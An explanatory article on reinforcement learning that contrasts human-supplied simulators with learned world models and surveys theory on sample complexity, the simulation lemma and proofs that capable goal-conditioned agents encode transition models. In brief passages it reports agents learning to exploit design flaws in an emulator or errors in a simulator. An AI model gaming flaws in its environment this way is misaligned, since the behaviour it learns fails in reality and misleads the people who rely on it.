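# What reinforcement learning agents learn about their environment, with a given simulator or a learned world model

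## Simulators, world models and the question in dispute

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, without being shown the right actions. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number, the reward, which it uses to adjust its later actions. The environment is everything the agent acts on and observes, such as a board game, a piece of software or the physical world. RL has produced programs that play backgammon, Go and chess better than any human, and it is now part of training large language models.

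Many of the best-known successes in reinforcement learning used a simulator, an exact copy of the task that runs fast and restarts on demand, which people and animals lack. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Other systems had to learn from experience how their environment behaves. Researchers disagree about what either kind of agent ends up knowing and how much of the credit belongs to the simulator, partly because "know" and "model" each have several meanings in the field.

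### A robot in four rooms

As an example, a robot has to find its way to a charging dock in one corner of a floor divided into square cells. The floor has four rooms, arranged two by two, with a doorway in each shared wall. The state is the cell the robot stands in, and the actions are one step north, south, east or west. The reward is 1 for reaching the dock, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. The transition function, also called the dynamics of the environment, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Here, a step into an open cell succeeds nine times in ten, and one time in ten the wheels slip and the robot stays in place. A step into a wall never moves it. The policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each cell.

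A reward is worth more sooner than later, so RL algorithms usually multiply it by a discount factor γ, a little under 1, for each step of delay. The value function is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward from a state onward. If γ = 0.9 and the robot always takes the shortest route to the dock, the value v of the cell next to the dock satisfies v = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × v, since a slip uses up one step and leaves the robot where it was. The solution is v ≈ 0.99. One cell further out the value is 0.88, and each extra cell lowers it by about another 11 per cent.

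These numbers rise towards the dock like a slope. The robot could climb it, but only if it had some way to tell which step leads to which cell. It can do without that if it stores a separate value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, and picks the action with the largest. The best possible action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the next action a′, and E is the average over next states, weighted by the transition function. Q-learning never computes that average. After every step, it moves the stored value a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the cell the robot actually reached, and over many steps the samples average out. The trained robot drives straight to the dock, but it has no record of where each action leads from each state. If someone moves the dock, almost all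 its stored values become wrong, whereas a transition function would still be correct.

A real robot is rarely told which cell it is in. It has a camera, and if the four rooms look alike, the same picture could come from any of four places. The robot then has to combine the picture with a record of earlier pictures and moves to form a state representation, an internal description of where things are now.

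### Three uses of a model

A simulator is a program, supplied by people, that computes what follows from an action. It may serve only to generate practice for an agent. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their deep Q-network, or DQN, on seven Atari 2600 games running on an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. The network's input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output was one action value for each joystick move. It had no access to the emulator's internal state. DQN beat earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. An agent trained this way can still learn behavior that depends on the simulator's quirks. Mnih and colleagues describe an earlier system that trained on exactly repeatable runs of the emulator and learned strategies that exploited design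 flaws in several games.

AlphaZero also uses its simulator to choose moves. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, computing every position from the rules of the game, which Silver and colleagues built in. Choosing actions by first working out their consequences is called planning. The four-room robot would be planning if it carried the floor plan and the slip probability as a small program and ran that program forward from its own cell before each step. AlphaZero depends on its simulator more heavily than DQN does, because its search cannot run without the rules, whereas a trained DQN needs the emulator only as something to play.

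A model that the agent learns can take over either job. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaces the rules inside AlphaZero's search with a learned model. The Dreamer family of agents, which began with *Dream to Control* (2019), uses its learned model to generate practice instead. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), trains its policy on imagined sequences of 16 steps, each starting from a situation in the agent's real experience. The policy then acts in the environment without looking ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this "background planning" and contrasts it with Dreamer's forerunner PlaNet, which planned while acting. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical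 AI* (2026) makes the same distinction.

An agent that learns a model still needs an environment to learn it from. MuZero plays its training games under the real rules, and the third Dreamer keeps gathering real experience alongside imagined experience. Dreamer 4 goes furthest in doing without an environment, but it still learned from recordings of Minecraft, a video game that people programmed. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on a fixed set of these recordings and then improved its policy entirely inside the learned model. It then obtained diamonds in the game, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without any practice in Minecraft itself.

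| System | Who supplied the dynamics | When the agent consults them | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2013) | People, as the Atari emulator | Never; the emulator only generates practice | The value of each action, from screen images |
| AlphaZero (2017) | People, as the rules of the game | At every move, inside the search | Move probabilities and the expected result of a position |
| MuZero (2019) | The agent, which learns them from games under the real rules | At every move, inside the search | A model that predicts reward, value and policy |
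| Dreamer (from 2019) | The agent, which learns them from its own experience or, in Dreamer 4, from recordings | In training, for imagined practice | A world model, a policy and a value function |

All four learned from software that somebody wrote, so in a loose sense people supplied the dynamics to all of them. Only AlphaZero had the dynamics in the strict sense, meaning that it could use the true dynamics to compute ahead.

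### What "model-free" leaves open

Textbooks divide RL into model-based and model-free methods. In model-based RL, the agent uses an explicit predictor of consequences to plan or to generate practice data, while model-free RL has no such predictor. DQN is model-free because, as Mnih and colleagues put it, the algorithm learns from samples of the emulator "without explicitly constructing an estimate" of it.

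The labels "model-based" and "model-free" describe an algorithm's parts, and both kinds of algorithm can contain the same parts. For example, the system in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) alternates between learning a model of the game and using ordinary model-free RL to improve a policy inside that model. We also can't tell from the label what a network has learned. If representing the layout of its environment helps a network predict reward, training may well produce such a representation even if nobody designed a component for it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point to reports of map-like representations in navigation agents trained with model-free methods.

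Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, goes further and writes that effective decision-making often requires a policy to capture relevant dynamics implicitly. Some policies can succeed without doing so. If a red lamp always hangs over the charging dock, a robot that drives towards red will get home from any cell with the lamp in view, even if its policy contains nothing about rooms or doorways. The lamp is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what makes the action right.

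The term "model-based" is no more informative about what an agent has learned about its environment. MuZero's model has to predict rewards, values and the policy correctly, but Schrittwieser and colleagues don't require it to reconstruct the screen or match the true state of the game. A value-equivalent model like this, if trained on the four rooms, could leave out the colour of the walls, and could treat two cells as one if every sequence of moves earned the same reward from both. DreamerV3's model also has to reconstruct its input images, so it keeps detail that MuZero's can drop.

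### Four things "knowing" can mean

The claim that the robot knows its four rooms may mean that it represents the present state, so that something inside it corresponds to being in the north-east room, two cells from the door. Li and colleagues say that a network contains such a representation if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal activations to a simplified description of the world. In their example, the description is a robot vacuum cleaner's place on a floor plan. They count the representation as learned only if no equally simple function could compute the same description directly from the input. AlphaZero's input already lists the pieces square by square, so finding the pieces again in its activations would be no evidence of learning.

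A stronger claim is that the robot predicts the consequences of its actions. This means that, given a cell and the action "north", something in the robot computes the next cell, or the probability of each possible next cell. A system can represent the present without being able to do this. For example, a satellite receiver computes where a car is but cannot compute what turning the wheel will do.

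A system can also make predictions without using them to act, so showing that an agent predicts does not show that it uses its predictions. In the first phase of training, Dreamer 4 learns to predict what Minecraft will look like after a given key press, but it has no policy yet. AlphaZero and MuZero use their predictions by construction, since they choose moves by searching over predicted futures. DreamerV3 is harder to classify. Its predictions shaped the policy during training, and the policy still takes the model's summary of the present as input, but the agent does not predict future states before it acts.

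Last, the claim may be that the agent seeks more such knowledge, as a robot would if it entered an empty room because it could not yet predict what was inside. If the reward is for reaching the dock, the robot gets none directly for seeking knowledge. DQN explored by taking random actions, which provide information but are not chosen to obtain it. At first all its actions were random, and the share then fell gradually to one in ten.

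High scores alone don't establish any of the four. Li and colleagues observe that a lookup table could correctly predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, but they think it unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. Others define a model by what a system can predict, and by that definition the table has one.

"World model" is used just as loosely. Zhu finds the term applied to predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and defines it broadly to include any useful learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Li and colleagues restrict their definition to the present state and leave the effects of actions for later work. Here, a world model is a learned predictor of what follows from an action. A representation of the present alone is a state representation, and a program that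 people wrote is a simulator, however accurate. MuZero and Dreamer therefore have world models by design. DQN and AlphaZero were not designed to have one, though their networks might contain something similar.

### The dispute

Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that "reinforcement learning is about understanding your world". The objection is that famous RL systems optimised their policies using dynamics that people supplied, so at least part of the understanding was in the program before learning began.

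The objection is based on a fact reported in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned by playing itself, but it also had the rules of the game as a ready-made model. Sutton does not champion simulators either. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and a former student hold that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator.

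The objection is right about AlphaZero's transition function, which the program never had to learn, but it is weaker as a claim about everything the program learned. The rules of chess determine the next position exactly, but for most positions they don't show who is winning. A beginner who has just read them can work out the result of any single move and will still lose. AlphaZero learned to estimate where the rules lead after many moves, and whether that counts as understanding depends on which of the four claims is meant. The objection has less force against DQN, because DQN received only the screen and the score and had no access to the emulator's internal workings.

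Zhu notes that when the dynamics are known, the main difficulty is planning, not learning how the environment behaves. Because chess is a finite game, its rules determine the value of every position. A program with the rules and unlimited time could compute these values exactly and would have nothing left to learn, but no computer has that much time, so AlphaZero had to learn.

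## What theory says an accurate simulator makes possible

How much a simulator helps an agent depends on which queries it allows. Theorists measure this by proving how many samples an agent needs to find a policy whose value is within a margin α of the best possible. A sample is one observed step, made up of a state, an action and the next state. These counts are for the hardest environment of a given size, so an ordinary task may need far fewer samples.

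### Three kinds of access

A robot in the four rooms has one unbroken stream of experience. It has to drive to a far doorway to find out what happens there, and it can't undo a mistake on the way. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, call such experience "irreversible". Agents that play games usually have slightly more freedom, because they return to the starting position after each game.

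With resets, an agent can also return to any state it has already visited and continue from there. Theorists call a program that permits this a local simulator. A generative model takes any state and action, even if the agent has never visited that state, and returns a next state drawn at random with the correct probabilities. This still provides less information than a full table of the transition function, since the robot would have to query the same step many times to work out that its wheels slip one time in ten. In chess, a move has only one outcome, so one query is enough.

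An agent with a generative model can use it to simulate a single stream of experience, so any guarantee for a single stream also holds with a generative model, as *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online list of results, notes. The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent with only a stream has to explore. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a generative model removes the need to explore. A robot that moves at random may take very long to find the dock, but with a generative model it can query every cell in turn.

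### Planning that learns nothing

Kearns and colleagues used a generative model to build a planner called sparse sampling. From the present state, it tries each of the k actions C times in the simulator. From every state that comes back it again tries each action C times, and so on to a depth of H steps. With two actions and three tries of each, the first step gives 6 states, the second 36 and the tenth about 60 million. The planner gives the states at the bottom of this tree a value of 0 and works back up:

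V̂ₕ(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × the average of V̂ₕ₋₁(s′) over the C sampled next states ]

At the top it takes the action with the largest estimate, and for the next move it starts again from nothing.

Choosing a move takes about (kC)^H simulator calls, whether the environment has a hundred states or infinitely many. A few samples aren't enough to show accurately where an action leads, but they can give a good estimate of the average value of the resulting states, and the choice of action depends only on that average.

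Kearns and colleagues proved that, in general, no planner can avoid making a number of simulator calls that grows exponentially with the horizon H, the number of steps after which discounting makes further reward too small to matter. In their proof, every state offers two actions that lead to two new states, and a reward of 1 is hidden at one random leaf at depth H. A planner with no other information has to search the leaves. For the discounted reward to be worth 0.1 at the start, the tree has about 22 levels and 4 million leaves when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 229 levels and nearly 10⁶⁹ leaves when γ is 0.99.

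The objection that famous RL systems owe their understanding to people applies most strongly to sparse sampling, which acts almost optimally using only information from the simulator. Sparse sampling is practical only over short horizons, but learning can help with this limitation. Kearns and colleagues note that a planner with an estimate of the value function can use it at the bottom of the search tree instead of zeros. AlphaZero uses its learned evaluation of positions in this way, so its search can stop long before the end of the game.

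Newer planners avoid the exponential growth in computation by assuming more about the environment. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) describes one that shares its sampled states between branches, which turns the tree into a graph. Its computation grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided that the shared states stay representative of where the different actions lead. In the hidden-leaf example, no two branches reach the same state, so the planner has no states to share between them.

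### Learning from a simulator's samples

An agent can also query the simulator in advance and keep what it learns. In the simplest method, the agent asks about every state and action N times, counts how often each next state came back, and plans as if these frequencies were the true probabilities. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that the total number of samples needed to estimate the best action values to within α grows as

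S × A / ((1 − γ)³ α²)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and logarithmic factors are left out. They also proved that no method can do much better. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes, the trade-off is the opposite of sparse sampling's: the cost is proportional to the number of states but only polynomial in the horizon.

It took longer to establish how many samples an agent needs to find a good policy than how many it needs for good value estimates. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) determines the number up to a constant factor, for agents that fix in advance how often they will query each state and action. The constant is large. For a floor of 100 cells with four actions, γ = 0.9, α = 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 16 million samples of every action in every cell. Mapping a floor would not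 take that many, so the formula is useful for showing how the number of samples grows but not for predicting how many a particular task needs.

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved that this method can find a near-optimal policy from too few samples to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. If any of 10,000 states can follow any other, a table of the transitions under one policy has 100 million entries. According to Chen and colleagues, when the horizon and the margin are held fixed, the samples needed to estimate that policy's value grow with the number of states rather than the number of table entries. As in sparse sampling, errors in single probabilities largely cancel in the average. So an agent may plan well with an explicit model that is wrong about most individual transitions.

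### What resets add

An algorithm whose requirements grow in proportion to the number of states is infeasible for chess, or for a robot that treats every camera image as a new state. Agents in such problems need a function, usually a neural network, that generalizes from familiar states to new ones. In the theory, the learner starts with a set of candidate value functions, and the question is what this set must contain.

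Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, with resets, it is enough for the set to contain the correct optimal value function. The proof requires the environment to have low "coverability", which roughly means that a single spread of states could cover everywhere that any policy might lead. The best earlier guarantees without resets require much stronger assumptions about the set.

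Resets help because the Bellman equation uses an average over next states, and a stream of experience may include only one next state per visit. Suppose the robot is next to the dock and a candidate function gives the correct value, 0.99. The observed target is 1 if the step succeeds and 0.89 if the wheels slip. The correct value differs slightly from the target in both cases, and the learner can't tell this noise from a real error. With resets, the robot can return to the same cell, repeat the step many times and compare the candidate's value with the average target.

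The algorithm in this proof takes too much computation to be practical. Mhammedi and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm, but it needs stronger assumptions. As practical evidence, they cite Go-Explore, a program that returns to states it has already found and explores from there. Go-Explore far outscored the best agents trained without resets on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires systematic exploration.

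How much resets help also depends on what the learner starts with. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that have a set of candidate policies but no candidate value functions. They proved that a local simulator does not make it feasible to find the best policy in the set, even if the set contains an optimal one. Starting from a supplied, well-spread selection of states is not enough either. Having both is enough in some environments where a very large number of observations come from a few underlying states, as when thousands of pictures all show the same cell. In these environments, their algorithm builds a small table that predicts how well each candidate policy would do, without modelling the observations.

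Resetting a language model to an earlier state is trivial. The state is the text so far, and *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes that feeding the model the text up to an earlier point returns it to its state at that point.

### How small errors add up

The results so far assume that the simulator is exact. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) drops this assumption for the related problem of predicting a sequence of outcomes, and its guarantee weakens as the simulator diverges from the real process. In RL, the standard result is the simulation lemma, which bounds how far a policy's value in an inaccurate simulator can be from its real value.

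Take one policy and run it both in the real environment and in a simulator. The rewards are the same in both and lie between 0 and 1 per step. Under this policy, P(s′|s) is the real probability that state s′ follows s, and P̂(s′|s) is the simulator's. The transition error ε is the sum over s′ of |P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)|, taken in the state where it is largest. The policy's real value V and its simulated value V̂ both satisfy a Bellman equation:

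V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The sum containing P − P̂ is the error in value from a single wrong step. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so an error of ε means the simulator has moved ε/2 of the probability from some next states to others. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the discounted total for a reward of 1 at every step forever. A single wrong step therefore changes the value by at most γε/(2(1 − γ)).

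The sum that contains V − V̂ is the damage from all later steps. If Δ is the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state, this sum is at most γΔ. Together,

Δ ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²)

With ε = 0.01, the simulator misplaces half a per cent of the probability at each step. The value can then be off by 0.45 on a scale of 10 for γ = 0.9, and by 49.5 on a scale of 100 for γ = 0.99.

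Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this bound overstates the error in value over long horizons. Its derivation adds newly misplaced probability at every step as if none had been misplaced before, so the total can exceed 1. The exact worst-case error is 33.1 out of 100 for γ = 0.99 and 0.43 out of 10 for γ = 0.9. A two-state example reaches this worst case. The real machine earns 1 per step forever, but the simulated one breaks down permanently with probability 0.005 per step. Half of the simulated machines have broken down after about 138 steps, and for γ = 0.99 the simulated value is 66.9 instead of 100.

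### Why an optimiser finds the errors

The lemma holds for every policy, but a policy chosen by an optimiser is more likely than most to have its value greatly overestimated. Suppose ten policies are each really worth 50, and the simulator's estimates are off by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 58. With a thousand policies it will be about 66, although the chosen policy is still worth 50. The chosen policy depends on random errors in the sampled model, so its value in that model is a biased estimate of its real value. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as the main difficulty in their proof.

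A simulator error in one place can be enough to make an optimised policy fail in reality. Suppose a simulator of the four rooms is right everywhere except that it treats one stretch of wall as open. A policy that uses the doorways has the same value in the simulator as in reality, so running it would never expose the mistake. A policy optimised in the simulator will go through the gap if that shortens the route, and the real robot will then push against the wall forever and earn nothing. This simulator is very bad by the lemma's measure, with ε = 1.8 out of a possible 2, because ε is set by the worst state. Roboticists meet the same problem when a policy exploits flaws in a physics simulator.

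Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the simulator falls short of the truly optimal policy by at most twice the value error. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.86 out of a possible 10 for γ = 0.9, but 66 out of a possible 100 for γ = 0.99.

A learned model's errors also depend on where its data came from. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma, in which the error also grows as the policy trained in the model departs from the one that collected the data. An agent that keeps gathering real experience, as DreamerV3 does, has a chance to correct the model in the states its new policy reaches.

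### When learning a model helps

A learned model contains no data beyond the experience it was trained on. The agent could instead store that experience and train on it repeatedly, which is called experience replay. If the robot has reached the dock once, it can replay the trip and pass the dock's value back along the route without driving it again. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, regard this stored experience as in effect a perfect model of everything the agent has seen. A learned model can improve on replay only by correctly predicting steps the agent has not seen. Value functions also generalise to new states, so it isn't obvious why a model should generalise better.

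Young and colleagues proved that a model-based learner never ends up with more candidate value functions than a model-free learner given the same data, and sometimes ends up with fewer. The result applies to deterministic environments where the learner knows in advance which transition functions are possible. The model-based learner rules out every transition function that conflicts with its data and keeps the value functions that belong to the rest. The model-free learner rules out only the value functions that break the Bellman equation on a recorded step, which is close to what Q-learning does with a fixed store of recorded steps.

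For example, suppose the robot's wheels never slip, but somebody may have swapped its north and south controls. It stands in the room diagonally opposite the dock, in a cell where the northern and southern routes to the dock are equally long. It tries "north" and moves north. A model-based learner can infer from this step that the controls are normal everywhere on the floor. A model-free learner can't rule out swapped controls, because the cells to the north and south have the same value and the step is consistent with both possibilities. The model-based learner loses this advantage if an action's effect in one cell implies nothing about its effect in any other.

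*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and Krishnamurthy, 2018) proves that the gap is exponential in some factored environments, where the state consists of several variables and each depends on only a few others. The proof covers a general class of model-free methods that, as Young and colleagues explain, distinguish states only by the values that actions might have in them. DQN receives the whole screen, so the proof may not apply to it. Young and colleagues also cite a proof by Dong and colleagues that in some environments the best policy is exponentially more complex to write down than the dynamics.

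Model-based methods have an advantage even where every state is separate. Chen and colleagues report that these methods reach the best possible sample counts with a generative model, a live stream of data or a fixed set of recordings, while standard Q-learning falls short in some cases. This doesn't contradict Young and colleagues, because their model-free learner can reuse its data any number of times, whereas standard Q-learning uses each step once and discards it.

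Young and colleagues tested whether neural networks benefit in practice by training agents on recorded steps from mazes of three by three cells. The recordings covered every possible step in mazes with one wall, but at most some of the steps in the test mazes, which had two. All agents learned action values with DQN, one by replaying the recordings and the others from steps generated by a learned model. When the recordings from a test maze covered only the path to the goal, the agents with a model learned the right moves and the replay agent failed. It had no record of wrong turns in that maze, and seems to have carried over wrong preferences from the one-wall mazes. When the recordings covered only the cell furthest from the goal, only an agent whose model predicted ten steps ahead succeeded. With no recordings from the test maze, every agent failed.

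In larger tests, where the agents gathered their own experience, a simple learned model beat replay in the more complex versions of two environments, one with random mazes and one with buttons to switch on. Young and colleagues chose these environments because their structure should be easy for a model to learn, so the tests show that the benefit exists but not how common it is. In an open grid with no such structure, the model did worse than replay, by a margin that increased with the grid's size.

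An agent can sometimes learn better in an inaccurate simulator than in a perfect one. In PanFlute, a task used by Young and colleagues, the agent has to activate n pipes in a particular order. Random play succeeds with probability 1 in nⁿ, or 1 in 387 million for nine pipes. In some of the harder versions, agents that practised in a learned model beat agents that practised in a perfect copy of the environment. The learned models wrongly predicted some reward when most of the pipes were active, which gave the agents partial successes to build on. Agents learned the task fastest in models that were frozen partway through training.

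All these proofs and experiments measure how hard it is to find a good policy, but they don't establish what information the finished policy contains. Suppose one robot queries a generative model of the four rooms for a few seconds, while another drives around the real floor for months. Both may end up with the same policy, a list of one action for each cell, which would work equally well in either robot.

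## Proofs about what a capable policy must encode

Suppose a robot has one goal and a choice of two actions. The first action achieves the goal with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, so the best policy takes the first. The same policy would be best if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.50, or 0.03 and 0.01. Someone who knows the policy is optimal can infer that the first action is at least as good as the second, but not how good either one is.

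### The information in one policy

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single reward function reveals exactly n log₂ m bits about an environment with n states and m actions. For a floor of 100 cells and four actions, that is 200 bits. If any cell could lead to any other, the floor's transition function would have 39,600 independent probabilities, so 200 bits would leave nearly all of it undetermined.

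The proof uses a symmetry between actions. If the effects of two actions are swapped in some states of an environment, the new optimal policy is the old one with those actions swapped in those states. Each of the mⁿ possible policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of all possible environments, and learning which policy is optimal narrows the possibilities to one of these shares. In the two-action example, this rules out half of all pairs of probabilities, which is one bit of information.

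This calculation assumes all transition functions are equally likely beforehand. Under other assumptions the policy may provide less information, but it can't provide more, because a list of 100 choices among four actions is only 200 bits long. That limit is the same whether the robot learned its policy from a few seconds with a simulator or from months of driving.

### How many goals narrow it to a number

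A robot reveals more if its policy takes the goal as an input, which makes it a goal-conditioned policy. Suppose an examiner wants to know how often a step north succeeds from a certain cell, but can only give the robot goals and watch its first move. The examiner sets a goal that the robot can achieve in two ways. It can step east first, and then at most k of its next ten attempts to go north from that cell must succeed, or it can step west first, and then more than k must succeed. There is no time limit, so the robot can always get back to the cell for the next attempt. Provided it keeps trying, only the first step affects its chances.

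If a step north succeeds with probability 0.9, the probability that more than eight of the ten attempts succeed is 0.74, and the probability that more than nine do is 0.35. A robot that always picks the likelier alternative will step west for every k up to 8 and switch to east at k = 9. If the step succeeded with probability 0.2, the robot would switch at k = 2. The examiner estimates the success probability by subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives 0.85 for the robot that switched at 9. With a hundred attempts, that robot would switch at k = 90 and the estimate would be 0.895. The examiner needs to see only the robot's first move for each k and never has to watch a step north.

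Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and no reward. The agent sees the true state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal requires some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps on a broken machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

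The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works inside, only about how well it performs. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. The policy must also be deterministic. Theorem 1 then states that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

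|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 51 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 201 | 0.003 |

Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening move takes one, so a depth of 51 allows 25 attempts and a depth of 201 allows 100. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, but a large error would mean choosing an alternative much less likely to succeed than the other, which would break the limit on its failure rate. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9) reveals the probability to within 0.1 if it maintains that performance to depth 501.

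The possible error is zero if a transition is certain or impossible, because any agent with δ below 1 has to avoid an alternative that can't succeed when the other one can. The bound is weak for rare transitions. With P = 0.001 and a depth of 201, the possible error is three times P, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen.

The bound also applies to each probability separately, so small errors can add up. Suppose an action leads to any of 100 next states with probability 0.01 each. At a goal depth of 201, each estimate may be off by almost 0.01. The total error could then be about 1, out of a maximum of 2, and the simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee for planning with a model that inaccurate. In environments like this, a policy has to handle much deeper goals before the theorem yields a model accurate enough to plan with.

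This theorem is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' result that an agent can plan well without accurate transition probabilities. Their agent has a single reward function, which lets errors in those probabilities cancel. The theorem's either-or goals isolate one transition at a time, so the errors can't cancel.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Theorem 1 requires a depth greater than 1. Richens and colleagues cover the remaining case in Theorem 2, where agents must achieve every goal right after their first action. They proved that a policy optimal for all such goals does not constrain any single transition probability.

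For each goal, such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so any choices are compatible with any value of P. When the effects differ, the policy may show that one action is more likely to work than another, as in the example of 0.9 and 0.2, but this doesn't bound either individual probability.

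### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and recovered a transition function from each agent's choices. They used a simpler set of either-or goals than the proof does. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most.

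Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still fairly accurate as long as an agent did well on average. This is evidence that the method works despite the uneven performance of real agents.

The experiment doesn't test whether agents trained without a model end up with one, because the researchers built the agent around a model. According to the paper's appendix, "the agent is model based". It fitted a transition function to its random steps and, when given an either-or goal, used this function to calculate which alternative was likelier. The recovery method used only the agent's choices.

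The results fit this reading. For the agents with only 500 steps, increasing the goal depth from 50 to 600 lowered the average error only from 0.157 to 0.155. These agents had tried each action in each state about five times, so their own models were poor. Deeper goals make it possible to recover an agent's model more precisely, but they don't make that model more accurate. A test of the model-free case would need an agent trained to pursue such goals by something like Q-learning, with no transition function in its design.

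### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes a deterministic policy and a fully observed state, but many practical agents choose between actions at random, and few see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires a failure rate below one half. This limit is needed because an agent can toss a coin between the two alternatives, and its choices then reveal nothing about the environment. Such an agent always succeeds with probability one half, and the best possible agent can at most double that, so the coin-tossing agent's failure rate on these goals is no more than one half.

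The guarantee for random policies is somewhat weaker. With P = 0.5, δ = 0 and 100 attempts, the largest possible error is 0.073 instead of 0.05. Cifuentes compares this with randomised algorithms, which often require less insight into a problem than deterministic algorithms do.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The goals in the original proof allow a huge number of sequences, since the successes may come in any order. His goals instead offer a choice between two streaks, for example 21 successful steps north in a row or a failure on the first attempt. With P = 0.9, the streak of 21 has probability 0.109 and the failure has probability 0.1, so the streak is the better choice. A streak of 22 has probability 0.098, so the failure becomes the better choice. If an agent makes both choices correctly, we can infer that P lies between 0.897 and 0.901.

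The theorem also holds for hidden states, even if every state looks the same to the agent and it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals "do not rely on moving intelligently around the world". With no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right cell and take the right action there, as many times as the goal requires. It might not notice that it has achieved the goal, because the goal refers to true states that it can't see. The agent only has to get the opening choice right, and it needs the probabilities to do that.

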